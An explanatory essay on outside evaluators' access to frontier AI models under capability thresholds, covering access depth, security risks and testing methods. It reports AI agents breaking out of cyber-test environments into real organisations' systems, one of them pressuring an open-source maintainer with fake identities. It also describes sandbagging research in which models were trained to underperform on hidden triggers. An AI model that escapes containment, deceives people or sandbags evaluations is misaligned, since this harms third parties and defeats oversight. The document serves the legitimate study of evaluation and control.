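# Should Outside Access to AI Models Shrink as They Become More Dangerous?

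## What are capability thresholds and outside access?

Companies that build the most capable AI models set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add stronger safeguards. One example is a model that can give real help with making a biological weapon. Outside access means that a developer lets people it does not employ examine a model, by giving them the model itself, information about it, and time. The two conflict because the safeguards usually limit who may use the model, and those limits also apply to researchers who want to check whether the company judged the threshold correctly.

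The American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic gave direct access only to vetted individuals and organisations.

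*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to check the second of these judgements using only published evidence. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of the higher threshold, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in an automated test on designing RNA sequences had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate the model's ability. Rerunning the test with more resources for the model would help settle this.

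Someone outside Anthropic cannot simply do that. The company sells a public counterpart, Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model with filters that block most biology research tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when the independent testing organisation Vals AI tried an earlier release, Fable 5, the filters blocked nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when a weaker model answered the blocked ones and 56 percent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, so neither score shows what the unfiltered model can do.

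### Thresholds at three developers

By December 2025, companies had published twelve frontier AI safety policies, generally called frontier safety frameworks. Nine of them include capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models.

Early versions of Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL is a set of safeguards, so its number describes a model's protections and only indirectly the model itself. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a short summary of the 2024 version, says that ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to models with higher-risk abilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 covered both deployment (filters, monitoring, vetting of users) and the security of the model's weights, the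 numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because, according to Stafforini's summary of the *System card*, its tests could not rule out that the model gave this kind of help with CBRN weapons. The safeguards can therefore apply before anyone has shown that a model has the dangerous ability.

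Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. Its reports now use two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It has become hard to judge whether a model has reached CB-2. In the system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a model) for Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged its newest release, Mythos 5.2 of November 2026, to be below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have led to a different one.

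OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The biological and chemical thresholds are the easiest to compare. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follows METR's survey.

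| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment attached, complete the production of a threat without human help |
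| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Companies have also restricted access to models because of cybersecurity risks. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie note that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its dangers, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.4-Cyber shortly afterward, in April 2026.

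### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator has. It divides access to the model by depth.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. It can go well beyond what the public gets. A developer may provide a helpful-only model, which is trained without refusals, or switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. An evaluator can then look for dangerous abilities before release and estimate how much the classifiers block. The written reasoning helps show whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. Nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the most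 a model can do.

Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who also has the token probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. Another grey-box tool is fine-tuning, or training the model further on data the evaluator picks. Fine-tuning can draw out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss, and Charnock and colleagues say it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

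With white-box access, an evaluator can read and change everything inside the model and train it towards any goal. The evaluator can read the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works, where researchers look for patterns that go with lying or honesty. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small changes would shift the model's output, to search for failures methodically instead of guessing at prompts. White-box access carries the greatest risk of leaks, but it does not require the developer to hand over a copy of the weights, since evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through an interface to its servers.

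An evaluator may also want to know what went into the training data, how the deployed product is set up, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards are running. A model that fails a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following a hidden instruction not to answer, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 asked that, at a minimum, an outside assessor be able to see all the unpublished data behind the judgement and ask follow-up questions. They point out that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had already done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

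Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels and argue that more of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find by prompting, even with the full training data.

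### Who the outsiders are

Unaffiliated researchers have no agreement with the developer. They use either the public product, subject to its filters and terms of use, or open models, whose weights anyone can download. In March 2024, before the current thresholds, more than 200 researchers signed a letter saying that company rules against misuse made auditors fear account bans and legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

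A contracted evaluator examines a model under an agreement with its developer. METR and Apollo Research often work this way. They see more than the public does, but the developer sets the terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

Embedded evaluators are contracted to work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The arrangement is new, and evaluators do not yet get that much access. OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, but that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security,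 intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also reports that Transluce, another assessor, may work only with the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models. AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did the organisations METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

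Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which companies and laboratories can apply for special permission to use Mythos. The programmes' stated purpose is beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. A hospital supplier that uses Mythos to find bugs in its own software may learn a good deal about the model without testing Anthropic's claims about weapons.

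The title question reflects a concern about inverse scrutiny, in which more dangerous models receive less independent examination. Inverse scrutiny is a trend across models, so a single restricted release cannot establish it. The evidence from Anthropic's recent models is mixed. The company gave outside parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks. Three organisations then tested its successor before release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal test frameworks or on configurations unavailable through the public interfaces, a practice it describes as common in the industry. Contracted evaluators and governments may therefore examine a dangerous model more closely than its predecessor while everyone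 else examines it less. Whether scrutiny has fallen overall then depends on how far those evaluators and governments can do the checks that everyone else would have done.

### Four ways for access to shrink

A developer can cut the number of people with access, the depth of their access, the time they have, or their freedom to publish. It can also cut one of these while increasing another.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and limited access to about 50 organisations for defensive security work. Everyone else had to judge the model by selected results. Schneier observes that Anthropic reported 89 percent agreement between security contractors and the model on the severity of bugs but gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders could not tell whether the successes were typical. Anyone may use the later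 Fable models, but only through the filters.

OpenAI's arrangements with outside researchers differ in how deep the access is and how long it lasts. After the July 2026 security incident in which its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on its premises. They had two days at first and six in total. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Apollo's access lasts much longer, at four months, but comes with the limits on staff and information already described.

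Evaluators may even lose freedom to publish as their access deepens, because they see more that a company regards as secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over full texts. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1, by contrast, had no access to the unfiltered model and did not need company approval to publish.

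There are three competing rules for outside access once a model crosses a capability threshold. The most restrictive is to reduce access. This makes sense if each additional person with an unfiltered model adds a real chance of theft or misuse, and if the developer's own tests are reliable enough to need little outside checking. The opposite rule is to increase access, on the grounds that a wrong judgement does the most harm when the model is most dangerous. This works only if outsiders find errors that insiders miss, and if there is some way to let them examine the model without spreading its dangerous capabilities.

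The remaining rule is deeper access for fewer people. It accepts the security argument for limiting how many people have access but rejects the argument for limiting how deep that access goes, so it works only if a small group can find what a large one would. Schneier doubts this because he thinks fifty companies cannot replace the expertise spread across a whole research community. He wants controlled access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which draws on a literature review and interviews with AI researchers, proposes giving outsiders the minimum access sufficient for their work. It found that this minimum varies greatly between research areas, so giving everyone the same depth of access would give some researchers more than they need and leave others unable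 to do their work.

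## Why might dangerous models call for less outside access?

Outside evaluators ask for a helpful-only model, or the ordinary model with its filters off. These are the versions developers have most reason to keep from other people, and that reason gets stronger as models become more capable.

### Evaluators need the most dangerous version

Evaluators often receive a model without the safeguards that a member of the public would have to get past before it would help with a cyberattack. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can switch off developers' filters against cyber misuse because it is a trusted testing partner, and evaluators of frontier models commonly work this way.

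Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in an attack. Anyone allowed to fine-tune the model or study its classifiers would also learn how to get around the public version's protections. Vetting lowers these risks, but the more people a developer vets, the more likely it is to make a mistake. A mistake does more harm when the model is more capable, so a developer that accepted the risk with an earlier model could reasonably refuse it with a more capable one.

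Misuse would also be hard to spot. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, explains that tests of hacking ability produce logs full of hacking, and most monitoring tools flag this legitimate activity as an attack. Irregular was writing about monitoring models, but anyone monitoring evaluators would face the same problem, because a dishonest evaluator's session would look much like an honest one's.

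The reply is that a developer's own staff already use these versions, so keeping outsiders away removes only the risk that outsiders would add. Charnock and colleagues list ways to reduce that extra risk: accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task needs, screening of personnel, and audit trails that record what each person did. They think these controls, which they take from other industries, would probably be enough, but nobody has yet shown that the controls would stop a determined evaluator from misusing a frontier model.

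Refusing outsiders the unfiltered version also has a drawback, because their results are then as hard to interpret as Vals AI's scores for Fable 5. So the argument gives a developer good reason to choose evaluators carefully and limit their number, but much less reason to give them a filtered model, since they then couldn't do the work it chose them for.

### Every outside organisation is another target

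When a model crosses a threshold, developers add protection for its weights, largely by cutting the number of people, accounts and machines that can reach them. An outside evaluator adds more of all three, and the developer doesn't fully control the additions. A foreign intelligence service that failed to break into a large AI company might be able to break into a small nonprofit that works for the company.

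Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project and has a direct interest in how much access outsiders get, because it develops frontier models.

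| Risk | What happens | Example from Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model | A former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets |
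| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor | WormGPT, a tool for criminals that its maker built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Meta's LLaMA, which reached a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023 |
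| Credential compromise | An attacker uses stolen logins | Thieves who took access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy Salesforce customers' data |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after it should have ended | A contractor's unprotected folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models |

Hurel and colleagues treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible result of the other seven. Their example is a criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool to attack at least 17 organisations.

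They note that the examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluation, and most have little to do with it. Only the LLaMA leak involved researchers who had been given access to study a model, and Meta had given them the model itself. The other cases involved a competitor, an employee, criminals, commercial suppliers and an ordinary office product. The list also mixes dangers to the public with losses to a company. A rival that learns how a developer trains its models costs that developer money, but it endangers other people only if it builds something dangerous with weaker safeguards.

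The taskforce also rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. It rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. It rated sending queries and seeing evaluation results lowest overall, although it rated queries high for the risk of bypassing safeguards. These ratings are expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They conclude that outside access needs protections suited to each kind of evaluation, "not a blanket restriction".

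A better example for the restrictive side came in April 2026, shortly before RUSI published. A small group on a private Discord channel got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg broke the story, and Fortune (2026) relays its main findings. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted with the help of information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported.

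Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It later reported that it had revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

The Mythos case is evidence that a third party can give outsiders a route to a model, even one that the developer has kept from the public. It is weaker evidence about evaluators, because the group got in through a supplier. If a developer concludes from the case that too many organisations have access, the obvious candidates for removal include vendors and the roughly 50 organisations with official access. Removing only the evaluators who check the developer's claims would leave most routes to the model in place.

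The risk also depends on what a thief could get. Someone with a stolen login can use a model until the developer notices and closes the account, while someone with the weights can keep using it indefinitely. The security argument is therefore strongest against giving outsiders a copy of the weights, which even white-box work doesn't require. It is weaker against letting them work on the model through the developer's servers. That still carries some risk, because anyone with enough queries can train an imitation on the answers, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

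### Test results can help attackers

An evaluator's findings can be dangerous even if nobody misuses the model during the test. A list of prompts that got past the filters would help others get past them. A reader would learn when to trust the model from a detailed account of which steps in making a weapon it explained correctly. Evaluators have found serious weaknesses. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many harmful requests) against the best-defended systems.

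Outside access creates risks even before anyone publishes. Evaluators keep transcripts, notes and scores on their own computers, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure from evaluation data as high. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge of one company's systems to another.

Some officials appear to find this argument persuasive. Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If the report is right, the instruction did not end all publication. AISI's posts from July, the month after Miller's article, include a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

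These are reasons to control what evaluators publish and how they store their findings, but not to stop them looking for weaknesses, because a weakness is there before an evaluator finds it and an attacker may find it through the public product. Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far such practices can help with AI safeguards. Hurel and colleagues recommend disclosure agreements and rules on how long evaluators may keep transcripts.

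Coordinated disclosure works less well for biology than for software. Once a company fixes a flaw in a program, a published description of it does little harm. If an evaluator publishes a model's correct explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer can block the model from repeating it but can't take it back from people who have read it. Some findings should probably stay secret permanently, though the developer and a government can still act on them.

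### Tests can harm people outside them

In the summer of 2026, several tests of hacking ability reached real people and organisations. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found signs that Claude might have accessed the internet, and stopped all of those evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents the next day and disclosed them on 30 July.

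Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet connection. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

The tests ran in an environment from Irregular, whose engineers had invented a company for the models to attack. The company's name happened to match a real domain, and the environment had internet access by mistake. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models attacked the real site, and some reached a working database. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

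The same scenario affected a few of Irregular's customers, which Irregular does not name. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test and operated the site with credentials it had found. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents with its coding model, but does not connect them to Irregular.

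AISI had a different kind of failure when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, though AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

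In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. Mistakes in the instructions also led some agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules, although others broke the rules despite having everything they needed. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

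AISI's failure rate of one run in 12 isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's much lower rate. AISI allowed internet access in every run, while Anthropic was searching a huge set of runs for the few in which a model got out of a supposedly closed environment.

### Fewer examiners or better containment?

Having fewer outside examiners would have prevented only some of these incidents. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Anthropic then became the second major developer to disclose such a failure in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). The Irregular incidents are hard to classify as internal or external, because a contractor built the environment and developers used it to assess their own models. A rule against outside evaluators would have prevented AISI's incident, but developers' own tests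 would have continued.

The Irregular case also shows a problem with relying on very few examiners. A mistake in one scenario affected models from more than one developer because those developers had hired the same contractor. If a developer gives deeper access to fewer people, it depends more on each of them being competent.

The test conditions better explain the incidents. AISI and Irregular were both running highly capable agents on attack tasks. The agents had a route to the open internet, and there was too little live monitoring to stop them in time. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, though it warns this may not hold as models get stronger. Irregular sells these tests, so it has an interest in saying they can be made safe. But AISI gives a similar explanation, and its remedies were mostly ordinary security measures.

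Time pressure may also have contributed. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations before a model's release. It doesn't blame the deadline for its mistake, but it now thinks evaluators should check before every run that no invented name matches a real one, and a longer schedule would make such checks easier. Giving evaluators more time is a form of wider access, and here it could make testing safer.

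Containment makes some tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a model that can't may look less dangerous than it is. AISI is trying to keep tests realistic by allowing only the connections each test needs. Simulation is another way to do this. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations let AISI study much the same behaviour that had caused its incident without exposing another maintainer to it.

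AISI had good reason to stop the tests until the repairs were done. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, that it could resume most of its evaluations. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default in tests like the one that failed.

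Anthropic's pause affected internal and external testing less evenly. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" but internal ones only briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. By 31 August it had resumed the external tests with a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. There was a reason for the difference, since the faulty environment came from outside the company. Still, for several weeks Anthropic could test its unreleased models for hacking ability in ways that outsiders could not, so a justified safety measure can reduce outside scrutiny even when no one intends it to.

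OpenAI promised to review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, while preserving independent evaluation. In October, it also described stronger containment for its own training and testing, including offline environments, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company evidently thought its internal practices were part of the problem too.

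One good reason to restrict access is that each evaluator that runs its own tests needs its own containment, and improvements at AISI or Anthropic don't protect tests run elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October, after those improvements, that involved the company Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation of model alignment, agents probed the website of Epoch, a research organisation, and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. A developer could reasonably refuse to give an unfiltered agent to any evaluator that can't show it can contain one, or could offer to host the tests itself. Given what happened in July, the developer would need to hold its own teams to the same standard.

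## What can outsiders miss if they can only query a model?

A developer that hosts outside tests on its own servers still has to decide how much of the model the evaluator can see. Black-box access, which lets the evaluator only send prompts and read the answers, is the easiest kind to secure. But safety claims usually cover everything the model might do, and the evaluator sees only its answers to the prompts that were tried.

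### What 30,000 clean answers prove

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone queries it. If the queries are independent, the chance that n of them produce no dangerous answer is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in 10,000, that chance falls to 5 percent at n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000. An evaluator who gets no dangerous answers in 30,000 queries can therefore reject a rate of one in 10,000 or higher at 95 percent confidence. The number of safe answers needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

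A test of 30,000 answers can miss rare failures. If the true failure rate were one in 20,000, an evaluator would have a 22 percent chance of seeing only clean answers, and a product that answers ten million requests a day would fail about 500 times a day. The evaluator also has to check the answers. If the screening program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the evaluator has about 30 false alarms to read. If it misses half of the dangerous answers, the evaluator needs about 60,000 samples for the same level of confidence.

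The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use, which fails when a behaviour depends on a trigger. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained a model to do badly at hacking challenges when the list of software tools in its prompt had the usual four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, its score rose by about 13 percentage points. An evaluator who kept the usual format could have run the challenges a million times without seeing what the model could do. Evaluators also cannot try every prompt, because there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

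### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor adds assumptions, such as the one about realistic prompts. One query that triggers a failure is enough to prove it exists. To build a case that a failure does not exist, the paper calls for giving auditors white-box access and also "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

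They also have three specific complaints about black-box audits. An auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it, which was Vals AI's problem with Fable 5. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. When a language model explains a decision, the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

Black-box auditors also can't use the model's gradients. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used an open model's gradients to build a prompt, then tried it on the closed models. This partly supports the view that black-box access is enough, because the researchers succeeded without seeing inside either closed model. But if an attack built on another model fails, the auditor learns little, since it may have failed only because the two models differ.

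Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show why access to a model's internals is valuable. If an auditor worries that a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal, queries alone only allow the auditor to compare examples. Access to the model's activations, its internal state, also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. This is better evidence than many unbiased answers, but it isn't conclusive, because the model might hold the information in a form that the classifier couldn't detect.

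Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models and has an interest in getting deeper access. Google had the opposite interest when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021 and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their paper reviews techniques and does not compare auditors who had different access to the same model, so it does not show how much difference access makes in practice. Later experiments give some idea of that.

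### What probabilities, fine-tuning and activations add

An evaluator who knows the worrying answer in advance and can see output probabilities can calculate the answer's probability without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of four tokens, each with a 10 percent probability, has a probability of one in 10,000. The method works best for short answers, such as a choice among four options. Instructions for making a toxin could be worded in countless ways, each with its own tiny probability, and the evaluator would have to add them all up. Probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they don't help to find a trigger. Charnock and colleagues add that output probabilities make scores less noisy, which partly makes up for a short testing period.

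Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower area than the hidden ability. Without demonstrations, rewarding good answers often worked too, though less reliably.

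Che and colleagues tested the same idea on dangerous knowledge that they had tried to remove from a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that scored 70 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose knowledge of one subject while keeping its general ability. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal states.

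After unlearning with the method that had the best overall score, the model got 26 percent on the biology test, about what guessing would give. The best prompting attack raised this to 28 percent, and the best tampering attack to 66 percent. An evaluator who could only query the model would have had good reason to report that the knowledge was gone.

The pattern held on 64 of the 65 versions of the model that the team tested, where the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompting attack. AISI also supplied a private prompting attack whose details most of the team didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat that one on 60 versions. The model probably already had most of the biology knowledge before fine-tuning, because the training used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Charnock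 and colleagues cite this work together with Hofstätter and colleagues' research on elicitation, also from 2025, as evidence that changing a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses entirely.

Che and colleagues used only one small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to frontier systems. Tampering results may also overstate what the public could do to a model through prompts alone. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that changing a model's behaviour from the inside doesn't imply that some prompt would have the same effect. But tampering results directly measure what someone could do with stolen weights, which the strictest security rules exist to prevent.

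A model's internal states, called activations, offer a third kind of evidence. Evaluators usually study them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, for example to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The evaluator then runs the probe while the model takes a test. In principle, this could reveal a problem even when the model's answers look innocent.

### A game of hide and seek

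Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tried all of these methods against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. One team built five models. Two sandbagged and three were benign, although some had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A separate team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models, they had two correct.

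| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on most tests | Benign (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | Sandbagging (right) | Unsure (counted as wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | Sandbagging (wrong) | Unsure (counted as right) |
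| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

In the first round, the auditors wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". But Cedar's builders had trained it to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model, so its wrong answers looked ordinary. They had also matched the weaker model's output probabilities, so those might have looked no more suspicious than the text. The auditors made the opposite mistake with Yew, a small model that was unaltered except for useless extra layers. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better and mistook its weakness for deceit.

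The probes pointed to Cedar across many tests and were arguably the best method of the first round, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. They had some reason not to, because the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the auditors found no clean way to correct for this. White-box access therefore gave them a correct signal about Cedar that they had no way to confirm.

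Training worked better. The auditors fine-tuned several of the models, each time on one correctly answered test question, and Cedar's scores jumped. Training would also have raised Oak's scores on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. They never trained Yew. Some benign models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. The auditors still believed that Baobab was hiding something.

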